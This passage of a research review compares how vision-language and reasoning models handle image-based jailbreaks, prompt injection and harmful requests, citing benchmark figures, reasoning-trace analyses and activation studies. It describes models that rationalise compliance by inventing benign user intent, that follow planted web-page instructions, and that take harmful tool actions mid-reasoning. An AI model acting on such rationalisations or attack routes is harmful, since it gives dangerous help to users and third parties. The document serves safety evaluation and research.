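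A jailbreak usually fails if the model misreads the picture, but in ordinary use a misreading can cause harm. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, compared questions that named an object with questions that said "this" and showed a photograph of it. Human raters scored the answers of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 80 prompts in each form. About 11% of answers were unsafe in each form, but the share rated safe and useful fell from about 67% with text to 48% with pictures.

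One prompt asked about jumping in front of a train. When the text named the train, all three open models explained the danger. When a photograph showed the train instead, one model replied that this was a still image and not a real place, and another answered with a single word. Replies like these count as safe in most tests, although they give very little help to a person who may be in danger.

The models clearly misread the picture in 38 cases. In 25 of these the answer was safe but useless, in 4 it was safe and useful, and in 9 (24%) it was unsafe, which is about twice the unsafe rate for all answers. Misreading may not be the cause, because the models that misread pictures most often may also be less safe in general. Still, a model's failure to understand a picture can't be relied on to prevent unsafe answers. In some of the 9 cases, the model recommended something unsafe that the user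 hadn't asked about.

*MSTS* (2025), the English test set that Noe and colleagues extended, reports a similar result for the older model MiniCPM-2.6. The model's unsafe answers rose from 2.5% with text to 7.3% with images, and answers that were safe only by accident rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. In one case, the model said yes when a user showed it a photograph of a person and asked whether to "hang them", but said no when the text made clear that the question was about a person.

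Noe and colleagues' use of human raters matters because the judge models they tested missed most of the unsafe answers. Without a reference answer to compare against, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o caught only 24% to 34% of the answers that people rated unsafe. Judges that could see the picture did somewhat better than those that couldn't.

### When a picture adds caution or credibility

In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests conversations where the risk depends on context, stronger models showed more awareness of safety when the relevant details were in an image than when the whole conversation was text. This may be because a photograph can show a hazard more vividly than a sentence, or because some developers trained their models to take extra care with images. Either reason could also explain the Llama results, but neither the caption experiments nor this benchmark can distinguish between the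 two.

An outside attacker doesn't write the request, so it matters more to them whether a model is more likely to believe the same material when it comes as a picture. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* tested this on harmless questions. It gave 13 models passages that contradicted what they believed, either as text or as a picture of the text, and counted how often each model consistently followed them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the picture more often than the text, by 32 points on one dataset and 20 on another. GPT-5.4 did too, by 11 and 3 points. Two older LLaVA models followed the text more often, by between 9 and 29 points. Misreading is an unlikely explanation, since three open models transcribed the pictures almost perfectly when asked.

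The way a system prepares images may explain some of these differences. The experimenters resized and divided images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, without changing the model's weights. They measured preference on a scale from −100, for a model that follows only the text version, to 100, for one that follows only the picture. Qwen's score fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Resizing LLaVA's images the way Qwen does moved its score only to −30.9, so image preparation can't be the whole explanation. But it can reverse a model's preference between pictures and text, which means a result for one model may not hold if its image settings change.

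## Reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

Open reasoning models usually comply with more harmful requests than their base models, but this counts as amplification only if the increase is larger with images than with plain text. The caption experiments found amplification in two pairs of models and none in the other two. Other comparisons cover more models, and several include a way to separate a general loss of safety from one specific to images.

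### The reasoning tax

In April 2025, Fang and colleagues compared five open reasoning models with the four base models they were built from. They sent the models harmful requests in ten categories, from illegal activity and fraud to financial advice, both as plain text and as image attacks. The average attack success rate was 59.52% for the reasoning models and 28.22% for the base models. They call this loss of safety the "reasoning tax". The gap is 31.30 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 37.44%. The reasoning models' answers alone, without their traces, still had a success rate 25.89 points above the base models', so the extra text given to the judge doesn't fully explain the gap.

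Fang and colleagues report average harm scores of 3.07 for the reasoning models and 1.43 for the base models, on the judge's scale from 0 to 5. Their abstract describes this gap as one "under adversarial attacks", but it seems to come mainly from plain text. Averaging the category scores in their MM-SafetyBench results gives 3.11 and 1.63 for plain text, close to the reported averages, but 3.90 and 3.49 for image attacks.

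The same results allow a calculation of A, the amplification contrast. For R1-Onevision and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, it is:

$$A = (4.24 - 3.62) - (3.60 - 1.52) \approx -1.5$$

The image attack adds about 0.6 points of harm in the reasoning model and 2.1 in the base model. Here are all five pairs, with the last column giving A for a second test set, which writes harmful requests into pictures:

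| Base model → reasoning model | Harm, plain text | Harm, image attack | A | A, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL → R1-Onevision | 1.52 → 3.62 | 3.60 → 4.24 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL → MM-Eureka-Qwen | 1.52 → 3.21 | 3.60 → 3.86 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2-VL → Mulberry-Qwen | 1.16 → 3.33 | 3.93 → 4.26 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT → Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.67 → 3.41 | 3.79 → 3.69 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
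| Llama 3.2 Vision → Mulberry-Llama | 2.26 → 1.99 | 2.55 → 3.44 | +1.2 | +0.9 |

In four of the five pairs, reasoning training reduced safety most on text-only requests. Qwen2.5-VL refused nearly all text requests about illegal activity, with an average harm score of 0.04, while R1-Onevision scored 3.03. Attack success in that category rose from under 3% to over 50%, which Fang and colleagues describe as a nearly 25-fold increase. On financial advice, the base model already scored 4.04 and refused few requests, so its refusals could not fall much further.

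The maximum score of 5 may hide some of the loss of safety on images. Qwen2.5-VL scored 3.60 under image attack, so its harm score could rise by at most 1.40, while its plain-text score could rise by 3.48. R1-Onevision's score rose by 45% of the possible increase on images and 60% on text. But a judge rarely gives every answer in a category a 5. If scores stop at about 4.6 in practice, the highest overall score in any category of this test, the shares are nearly equal, at 64% for images and 68% for text. For illegal activity, where the base model had more room to get worse on images, the share was larger for images (73%) than for text (60%). The results therefore show a large general loss of safety, but they don't settle whether the loss was proportionally larger on images or on text.

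The baseline is also plain text rather than a harmless picture. Zhang and colleagues' blank-image experiment showed that adding any image can make a model refuse more or less often, so part of each value of A may be unrelated to what the pictures contained.

Mulberry-Llama, the exception, became slightly safer than its base model on plain text but much less safe under image attack. All three Mulberry models came from the same general method applied to different base models, yet A is strongly negative for two and positive for the third. This suggests that the sign of A depends more on the base model than on learning to reason. The image attack raised Llama 3.2 Vision's harm score by only 0.29, compared with more than 2 points for the other base models, so it was unusually cautious with images to begin with. The largest amplification in the caption experiments also came from a model built on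 Llama 3.2 Vision. In both cases, further training seems to have removed a caution about images that most of the other base models lacked.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that long reasoning traces shift a model's attention from the image towards the text. If so, a harmful picture would have less effect on a reasoning model than on the model it was built from, but the reasoning model would also be more likely to overlook a hazard that only the picture shows.

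### The same loss without images

Text-only models also lose safety when they reason. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 75.6% with thinking off and 52.0% with it on. Pangu-Embedded-7B scored 99.8% and 75.0%. These drops of about 24 points are similar to those that studies of multimodal models attribute to reasoning.

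*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that text models become more willing to follow malicious requests after a small amount of extra training on maths problems with worked solutions, and also when they are prompted to reason step by step, which leaves their weights unchanged. This greater willingness can therefore come from training, from writing a reasoning trace, or from both, and comparing a reasoning model with its base model usually doesn't show which.

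### More jailbreaks, but sometimes better hazard recognition

Lou and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on five benchmarks, and also tested the base models for seven of them. The table shows the change from base to reasoning model in percentage points. The first three columns measure attack success, so an increase is worse. SIUO and MSSBench measure whether a model recognises a risk that depends on the picture and the text together, so an increase is better.

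| Reasoning model (base model) | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreaKV | SIUO | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT (Llama 3.2 Vision) | +29.0 | +33.8 | +27.9 | −10.2 | −0.6 |
| Mulberry-Llama (Llama 3.2 Vision) | +11.6 | +26.3 | +7.5 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| LlamaV-o1 (Llama 3.2 Vision) | +3.6 | +15.5 | +7.9 | −3.2 | −0.7 |
| R1-Onevision (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | +5.0 | +13.1 | +19.6 | −12.6 | −1.1 |
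| Kimi-VL-Thinking (Kimi-VL) | +6.6 | +13.8 | +11.4 | +10.9 | +1.0 |
| LMM-R1 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) | +3.5 | +2.0 | +6.1 | −3.0 | +0.7 |
| MM-Eureka (InternVL2.5-8B) | +0.8 | +0.5 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Attack success rose in 20 of the 21 comparisons, by 11.5 points on average. That average depends heavily on one base model. Attack success rose by an average of 18.1 points for the three models built on Llama 3.2 Vision and 6.6 points for the other four. LLaVA-CoT accounts for more than a third of the total increase.

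The training method may matter too. LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka, which changed least, learned to reason through reinforcement learning with simple rules for scoring answers. LLaVA-CoT learned from worked examples, which teach a model to imitate a whole style of response and might overwrite its tendency to refuse. But Fang and colleagues found a large loss in MM-Eureka-Qwen, another model from the MM-Eureka project built on a different base, so reinforcement learning doesn't reliably preserve refusals.

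Kimi-VL-Thinking became easier to jailbreak on all three attack benchmarks but better at recognising hazards on SIUO, where its score rose from 25.0% to 35.9%. Lou and colleagues give an example in which the base model answers at once and misses the danger, while the reasoning model finds it by working through the details. The kitchen robot needs this ability to notice that the bowl is metal. A model can gain it and still refuse less often, because paying closer attention to a scene does not necessarily make the model decline a jailbreak request, whose harm may already be plain.

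Kimi-VL-Thinking's 10.9-point gain on SIUO is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The scores imply a test of about 167 questions, so the margin of error for a difference of this kind is about 10 points, only just below the gain. R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT fell by about as much as Kimi-VL-Thinking rose, and scores fell by an average of 2.5 points across the seven pairs. Lou and colleagues also name MM-Eureka among the models that improved at recognising risks, but its score was unchanged on SIUO and slightly lower on MSSBench.

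MSSBench provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning, because most of the models barely distinguished safe scenes from dangerous ones, with or without reasoning. Half of the scenes are safe, so a model that treated them all as safe would score about 50%. None of the models scored above 58% as released, and the seven open reasoning models whose base models were also tested scored between 48.9% and 54.1%.

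Differences between developers were much larger than the average effect of reasoning training. On FigStep, attacks succeeded 89.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 32.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. Neither has a public base model for comparison, so these figures can't show the effect of reasoning on either one.

### When understanding the request is the hard part

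Better reasoning may also remove the accidental protection a model has when it can't work out what the attacker wants. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Side Effects of Being Smart* with 2,676 requests, each spread over two to four images that the model had to combine to find the harmful meaning.

Two of the 19 models the experimenters tested have a close counterpart without reasoning training. Attack success rose from 74.7% for Kimi-VL-Instruct to 78.2% for Kimi-VL-Thinking, and from 81.4% for InternVL3-38B to 85.3% for Skywork-R1V3. These increases of 3.5 and 3.9 points would exceed the margin of error if all the requests were independent. But the experimenters generated the requests from 600 original questions, so the true margin is wider and either increase could be due to chance.

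Chen and colleagues also had a judge model sort the safe answers by type, which helps explain the increases in harmful answers. Misunderstandings made up 21.3% of safe answers for Kimi-VL-Instruct and 10.1% for Kimi-VL-Thinking. As a share of all answers, they fell from 5.4% to 2.2%. This 3.2-point drop is almost as large as the 3.5-point rise in harmful answers. For the InternVL pair, misunderstandings fell by about 1.5 points, less than half the rise in harmful answers.

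Refusals that correctly named the harm made up less than 1% of answers from each of the four models, and were slightly more common in the reasoning versions than in the models they were built from. Most of the safe answers were generic or evasive replies that gave the attacker nothing useful.

The reasoning models from Google and OpenAI behaved very differently. Attacks succeeded 50.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39.2% against Gemini 3 Pro, and 15.3% against GPT-5.1, compared with 69.6% against the older GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training. GPT-5.1 refused and correctly explained the harm in about 74% of all its answers. It understood the requests, so skill at combining pictures doesn't have to make a model more harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that the danger is greatest for models with just enough skill to solve the puzzle. Differences in safety training between developers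 would also explain the pattern, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations.

The way the experimenters built the benchmark inflates its success rates. They tried each candidate request on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and revised it for up to five rounds to get a harmful answer. This favours requests that a small model without reasoning training can already understand, which may hide some of the advantage that better reasoning gives an attacker. The benchmark also has no text version of the requests, so it can't be used to calculate A.

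### Newer models and conflicting scores

In *Mitigating Safety Context Amnesia in Multimodal Reasoning Models via Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning*, Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of models before adding their own defence. For each pair, the table gives the share of harmful inputs handled safely by the model without reasoning training, then by its reasoning counterpart.

| Pair | VLSBench | MM-SafetyBench | HADES |
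|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL Instruct → Thinking | 55.3% → 29.3% | 62.2% → 46.2% | 80.1% → 83.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision → LLaVA-CoT | 16.9% → 17.3% | 14.7% → 14.7% | 4.7% → 40.0% |
| InternVL2.5 → MM-Eureka | 16.0% → 12.7% | 34.9% → 25.6% | 73.3% → 72.5% |

The Qwen3-VL models are more recent than most of the models above, but they are parallel versions, and neither was built from the other. The Thinking version did much worse on VLSBench, where the picture shows the danger and the text looks harmless. Dong and colleagues argue that the model identifies the danger but then interprets the request as innocent and reasons from that interpretation. If they are right, the text is leading the reasoning away from what the picture shows. An attacker could exploit that, but it is close to the opposite of a picture steering the model towards harm.

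Errors by the judge may explain part of the Qwen gap. Dong and colleagues found that, with their defence switched on, the judge often marked long refusals and safety explanations from Qwen3-VL-Thinking as failures. The same error seems unlikely to explain the whole gap without the defence, because the judge would have to mislabel about 26% of the model's safe answers on MM-SafetyBench and 47% on VLSBench, but hardly any on HADES.

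The Llama results are harder to trust. Lou and colleagues found that the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench rose from 38% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 72% for LLaVA-CoT, while Dong and colleagues found about 85% for both models on nominally the same test. On HADES, LLaVA-CoT was 35 points safer than its base model. The two groups used different judges, and Lou and colleagues used only one type of image from the benchmark. If those choices can change a base model's score by 47 points, a single published difference between a reasoning model and its base deserves little confidence unless it also appears with a second judge.

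Reasoning barely reduced refusals of harmful requests in a more recent model, Qwen3.5-9B. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* gives the model's refusal rates for direct harmful requests in eight image conditions. It refused 97.0% to 99.6% of them with thinking off and 96.8% to 98.5% with thinking on. Its refusal rate for harmless requests differed by no more than half a percentage point in any condition, so it didn't maintain its refusals of harmful requests by becoming more cautious overall when it reasoned. Because the harmful requests were undisguised and the model refused nearly all of them, a larger difference could still appear under stronger attacks. Still, the older open models above often failed on undisguised text requests, so this result shows that developers can avoid the reasoning tax on such requests.

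### An image tool used beforehand

*When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* reports that using an image tool beforehand made models harder to jailbreak. The models used the tool as part of a harmless visual puzzle, then received the harmful question with its own picture. On Qwen3-VL-235B, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time when the harmful question came first and 23.8% when it came after the tool step.

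All seven models tested improved, by between 6.9 points for Llama-4-Scout and 23.2 points for Gemma-3-12B. With 202 questions per condition, the margin of error for the Qwen difference is about 9 points, and all seven models are very unlikely to have moved in the same direction by chance.

The content of the returned image made little difference. Attack success on Qwen3-VL-235B was 24.8% when the experimenters substituted a harmless image, 26.2% with an unsafe-looking one and 25.7% with a white or noise image. Attack success was higher when they placed a generated image in the conversation without a tool call, at 38.1% for a neutral image and 35.6% for a harmful one. The text-only control had already ruled out the earlier exchange alone as the explanation, so the protection seems to require both a tool request and a returned image.

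The tool step involved an unrelated puzzle and ended before the harmful question arrived, so the result isn't evidence that reasoning about a harmful request makes a model safer. The step may have made the models more careful, or it may have made them refuse more requests of every kind. Sending harmless questions after the same step would help distinguish these explanations. The result is still evidence against the view that every extra step of visual reasoning gives an attacker another opening.

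### Thinking for longer

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from measures the effect of the further training. It doesn't show whether the reasoning model becomes safer when it thinks for longer, which could be true even if the training weakened its refusals.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied this with the company's o1 models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They increased inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, by letting the models reason for longer. In a test with hostile instructions planted in a web page, attack success fell to zero in most settings as reasoning increased. Forty human testers who tried to jailbreak o1-preview needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

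Longer thinking helped much less when an automated attacker could reword requests for dangerous information. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the wording, leaving a question that the model's rules arguably allowed it to answer. More thinking can't resolve that ambiguity, though it can help a model apply a clear rule.

Zaremba and colleagues asked a version of o1 with vision to identify objects in photographs, including some from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with small pixel changes meant to cause misidentification. Accuracy improved with more thinking. But McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that attack success on Attack-Bard fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of thinking shown, whereas it fell to near zero in some text experiments. Some of that improvement may not be resistance to attack, since accuracy on the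 unaltered photographs improved too.

McDonald and colleagues attribute the weak result to the poor quality of the information that reaches the reasoning. They showed LLaVA-v1.5 an altered photograph of a coot, a black water bird, and it described an abstract picture of a person swimming. When they gave that description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to choose a label, it chose "seashore" whether it did a little thinking or a lot, because nothing in the description pointed to a bird.

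They predicted that reasoning would help more if the vision encoder had first been trained to handle altered images, a process called adversarial training. To test this, they compared models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each model identified the photographs with and without a prompt to reason first.

| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered photographs | Altered photographs |
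|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

Reasoning helped the two adversarially trained models about as much on altered photographs as on unaltered ones. For the other three, the gain on altered photographs was at most half the gain on unaltered ones. McDonald and colleagues count only the adversarially trained models' gains on altered photographs as statistically significant, but they used a strict 1% threshold. The gains of 6.5 points for LLaVA-v1.5 and 5.0 for Qwen would have been significant at the usual 5% threshold. Without adversarial training, reasoning therefore seems to help less on altered photographs, rather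 than not at all.

The contrast was sharper in a version of InternVL 3.5 trained to reason. Thinking for thousands of tokens per image produced significant gains only after the model's encoder was retrained. In one example, the retrained model's trace included 28 references to a weevil's snout, and its answer was right. The original model's trace included four, but it concluded that the snout was absent and got the answer wrong.

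All of these image experiments concern misidentified objects, not harmful requests. They are most relevant to attacks in which an outsider wants a robot to mistake a metal bowl for a ceramic one. They do not show whether longer thinking protects a model from a harmful picture that it sees correctly.

The closest evidence on harmful requests comes from text. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the length of the reasoning traces of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer traces helped the models ignore planted instructions when the prompt had told them to. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of these instructions with the shortest traces and about 75% with the longest. Longer traces made no clear difference to how the models handled direct harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. So in these models,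 longer reasoning did not clearly reduce or increase the reasoning tax, at least in the final answers.

The traces themselves became less safe as they grew. On harmful requests, the share of traces free of harmful content fell by 20 to 40 points. Wu and colleagues offer a simple argument for why this should happen. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, then the probability that a trace of L tokens contains harmful material is at least:

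$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

If p is one in 10,000, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption is strong, because once a refusal is firmly established in the trace, the model may have almost no chance of writing anything harmful afterwards. Even without this assumption, extending a trace can't reduce the amount of harmful material it contains.

A malicious user benefits from a harmful trace only if they can read it, and many companies hide traces. Hiding them gives less protection when the model can call tools before it finishes reasoning. Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker could then trigger a harmful action partway through the trace, before there was a final answer to check.

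## Evidence from reasoning traces and model internals

If an image leads to harmful answers by making the reasoning trace harmful, such answers should be more common after harmful traces than after harmless ones. They are, but the difference is modest and could have causes other than the trace.

### Harmful answers after harmless traces

Lou and colleagues judged traces and answers separately for five reasoning models on FigStep, a test set of 500 harmful requests written into pictures. They report how often each combination of safe or unsafe trace and safe or unsafe answer occurred. For R1-Onevision, 57.0% of all cases had an unsafe trace, and 42.8% had both an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer. The rate of unsafe answers after an unsafe trace was therefore 42.8/57.0, or 75.1%. The same calculation for all five models gives:

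| Model | Unsafe traces | Unsafe answers after an unsafe trace | Unsafe answers after a safe trace | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 57.0% | 75.1% | 68.4% | 6.7 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 61.0% | 89.5% | 77.4% | 12.1 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 52.8% | 91.3% | 78.4% | 12.9 |
| Skywork-R1V | 53.0% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9 |
| QVQ-Preview | 28.6% | 84.6% | 65.4% | 19.2 |

R1-Onevision's gap is within its margin of error of about 8 points. The other four gaps are too large to be chance.

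The published shares don't always add up to 100%. QVQ's total 99.8%, with one request missing, but Kimi's total only 91.6%. Lou and colleagues report in their main results that 87.0% of Kimi's answers were unsafe, while the cross-table accounts for 78.6%, so all the missing cases seem to be unsafe answers. Kimi's true gap could be from 9 to 14 points, depending on which traces preceded those missing answers.

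Even if the whole gap were causal and a developer could make every trace safe without changing anything else, LLaVA-CoT's rate of unsafe answers on this test would fall only from 84.8% to 77.4%, and R1-Onevision's from 72.2% to 68.4%.

But the traces may not cause this gap, because some requests are more likely than others to produce both an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer. Suppose a hypothetical model writes unsafe traces for 80% of one half of the requests and 30% of the other half. Its answers are unsafe 95% of the time in the first half and 65% in the second, whatever the trace contains. Over all requests, unsafe answers would follow 87% of unsafe traces and 72% of safe ones, a 15-point gap even though the traces have no effect on the answers.

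The labels could also hide an effect. A judge that mislabels traces at random makes the gap look smaller. A model can also decide to comply in a trace that contains no harmful content, for example by describing the picture and planning to follow the instructions in it. Lou and colleagues report that models sometimes skip deep thinking about an unsafe request and produce the harmful material only in the answer. The model may still have decided to comply in these "safe" traces.

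Fang and colleagues found a much tighter link between harmful reasoning and harmful answers. They gave 1,000 adversarial requests to R1-Onevision, MM-Eureka-Qwen and Mulberry-Qwen. When a reasoning trace scored above 3 on their harm scale, the answer did too in 90.9% of cases, and 93.7% of harmful answers followed a harmful trace. In Lou and colleagues' data, only 59% of R1-Onevision's harmful answers and 34% of QVQ's followed a harmful trace.

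The two percentages from Fang and colleagues also limit how often harmful answers followed harmless traces. If a share u of all traces was harmful, the rate is:

$$\frac{u}{1-u}\left(\frac{0.909}{0.937} - 0.909\right)$$

With 80% of traces harmful, this gives 24%, so the gap would be 67 points. Both groups tested R1-Onevision and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but their requests and scoring rules differed. Because the result varies this much between two similar studies, it can't establish how strongly traces and answers are linked, or why.

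### When the trace is harmful and the answer is not

Sometimes a model's reasoning trace contains harmful content but its answer is safe. In one example from *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for text-only reasoning models, Qwen3-8B described detailed ways to get around drug detection in its trace, then refused to give them in its answer.

Fang and colleagues call this "self-correction", but they give several figures for how often it happens. They report in their abstract that safe answers overrode 16.9% of jailbroken reasoning steps, but give 16.23% in the introduction and 12.4% in the results section. The 90.9% figure would leave only 9.1%. These numbers can't all describe the same set of traces, though some may cover different models.

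In Lou and colleagues' data, the share of unsafe traces followed by a safe answer ranges from 9% for Kimi-VL-Thinking and Skywork-R1V to 25% for R1-Onevision. They attribute these safe answers to self-reflection, in which the model eventually recognises the harm. R1-Onevision's results cast doubt on that explanation, because it gave safe answers after 32% of its safe traces, not much more than the 25% after unsafe ones. A model whose answers depended little on its traces would produce the same pattern without correcting anything. A safe answer should count as a correction only if the trace or answer contains an explicit change of course.

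### Seeing the danger and going ahead

In rationalisation, the reverse of self-correction, a model's output identifies a request as harmful and then gives a reason to help. Lou and colleagues found responses that recast the user's intent as educational, humorous or fictional. One describes the activity as illegal and dangerous, then calls the exercise hypothetical and continues answering.

Models can reason themselves into complying with harmful requests without an image. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied text-only models that had learned to reason from mathematics and code. On 313 plainly harmful requests, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against the base models and 60% to 95% of the time against the reasoning models. In 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, the trace showed that the model had persuaded itself to comply, often by assuming,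 with no basis in the request, that the user was a security professional or a novelist. In more than 85% of these traces, the model had also correctly reasoned that the request was harmful. When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe.

So the models could still recognise harm. But the excuse might have caused them to comply, or they might have produced it because they were going to comply anyway. To investigate, Yong and Bach studied the activations of one of the models, s1.1-7B, which are the vectors it computes at each layer of processing. They first derived a "compliance" direction from the difference between the base model's activations when it complied and when it refused, and found a second direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way. They then measured how far s1.1-7B's own activations lay along each direction. In a worked example, sentences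 that offered an excuse moved s1.1-7B towards compliance and lowered its measured perception of harm.

They also pushed the activations back towards perceived harm just after the excuse, which could restore a refusal. This shows that perceived harm affects the outcome, but the same push might restore a refusal anywhere in the trace, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the excuse. The excuses could also jailbreak other models that had not written them, which is better evidence that the words themselves matter.

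s1.1-7B already leaned strongly towards compliance at the last token of the request, before it had written any reasoning, whereas its base model leaned strongly towards refusal. The reasoning training had therefore changed the model's initial leaning as well as its reasoning trace.

### How early the outcome is settled

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of four open text-only models to predict from the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning trace whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one random case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the first word did little better than chance. The internal state predicted the outcome only weakly through most of the request, but its predictive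 power rose sharply near the end of the request.

They also cut traces short and sampled eight final answers from each partial trace. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the measure of how open the outcome remains is:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,4q(1-q)\,]$$

This measure is 1 when a model is equally likely to refuse or not, and 0 when it always refuses or never does. After the first fifth of the reasoning trace, it was already below 0.2 in all four models. A steady 95-to-5 split would give a value of about 0.2.

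Between 15% and 34% of the traces read like a debate, switching at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers before and after each switch and found that 71% to 92% of the switches made no significant difference to the refusal rate. When a switch did make a significant difference, the answers nearly always shifted in the same direction as the trace.

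Ri and colleagues conclude that the trace is largely after-the-fact rationalisation. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion somewhat better, because an outcome that is fixed after a fifth of the trace could have been fixed by the request or by that first fifth, and the measure above doesn't distinguish between the two. It would help to compare refusal rates across different opening passages for the same request. If the rates differ a lot, the opening has real influence on the outcome.

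Switching reasoning off is a cruder test, and the results conflict. In Ri and colleagues' experiments, between 70% and 97% of requests had the same majority outcome whether reasoning was on or off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers in three sizes of Qwen3, including from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B. In *SafeRBench* (2025), however, reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and the smallest and largest ones riskier.

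None of these models was given an image, but an image can change a model's internal state before any trace begins. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared requests that included pictures with the same requests using captions instead, in two older models without reasoning training, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. A classifier reading the models' middle layers could tell safe requests from unsafe ones about 90% of the time with captions, but only about 65% with pictures. A classifier trained on the captioned requests labelled about 70% of the unsafe picture requests as safe.

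To measure the shift, they took the average activation for safe captioned requests minus the average for unsafe ones and called it s. They then took the average for requests with pictures minus the average for the same requests with captions and called it m. The alignment between the two is:

$$\cos(m, s) = \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert m \rVert\, \lVert s \rVert}$$

Attacks succeeded more often when the picture moved the model's representation of the request further towards the region the model treats as safe. When Zou and colleagues removed the part of the shift in that direction, the models became safer, so the shift contributed to the attacks' success.

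*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in two newer models, Qwen3-VL and VisionReasoner. The models' internal representations of harmful requests to locate an object in a picture were closer to the harmless region than those of matched harmful questions. Both kinds of prompt include a picture, so the difference comes from the type of task rather than the presence of an image.

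If an image makes a dangerous request look safe before the model starts reasoning, the reasoning trace may repeat the mistake. The trace would then look harmful or complacent even though the harm began earlier. The image could still act through the trace, since a model that starts by treating the request as safe will probably write reasoning that does the same and then build on it.

### Safety Context Amnesia

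Dong and colleagues propose a mechanism that operates during reasoning. In what they call "Safety Context Amnesia," the model detects the danger in a picture, but harmless text leads it to interpret the picture as innocent.

The paper's opening example uses a picture of a street protest that contains the word "HATE". GPT-4o refused when the text asked how to incite the crowd further. When the text asked for catchy phrases to make a message stand out at a gathering, the model noted the word, described the request as one about effective communication, and supplied phrases. Both requests used the same picture, so the comparison shows the effect of the text. GPT-4o also has no reasoning training, so it is an odd choice for introducing a failure of reasoning models.

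The main evidence comes from LLaVA-CoT. Dong and colleagues measured how much attention the model gave to the dangerous part of each picture, layer by layer. In the early layers, attention was high whether the text was harmful or harmless. In the deep layers, it collapsed when the text was harmless. They also report scores for representative layers in two models:

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 21 | Layer 32 |
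|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Dong and colleagues describe this as attention declining "as reasoning deepens", but they measured the decline across layers, not over the course of a trace. Every token passes through all the layers, including the first token of an answer from a model that never reasons, so a decline from layer 10 to layer 32 can't show that the model became less sensitive to the danger as its trace went on. Showing that would require measurements at successive points in the trace. Showing whether reasoning training contributed would also require a comparison with the base model.

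Some decline in attention to the image is also normal. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked this attention in eight recent models working on ordinary puzzles and mathematics. Attention peaked in the middle layers and was weak in the last ones. They warn that attention may not measure what causes an answer, so they also tested the models with the visual tokens removed from the later layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, removing the tokens from roughly the last five lowered accuracy on LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, from 50.9% to 47.5%, and changed accuracy on three other test sets by less than a point. Removing them from roughly the last fifteen lowered LogicVista accuracy to 26.1%.

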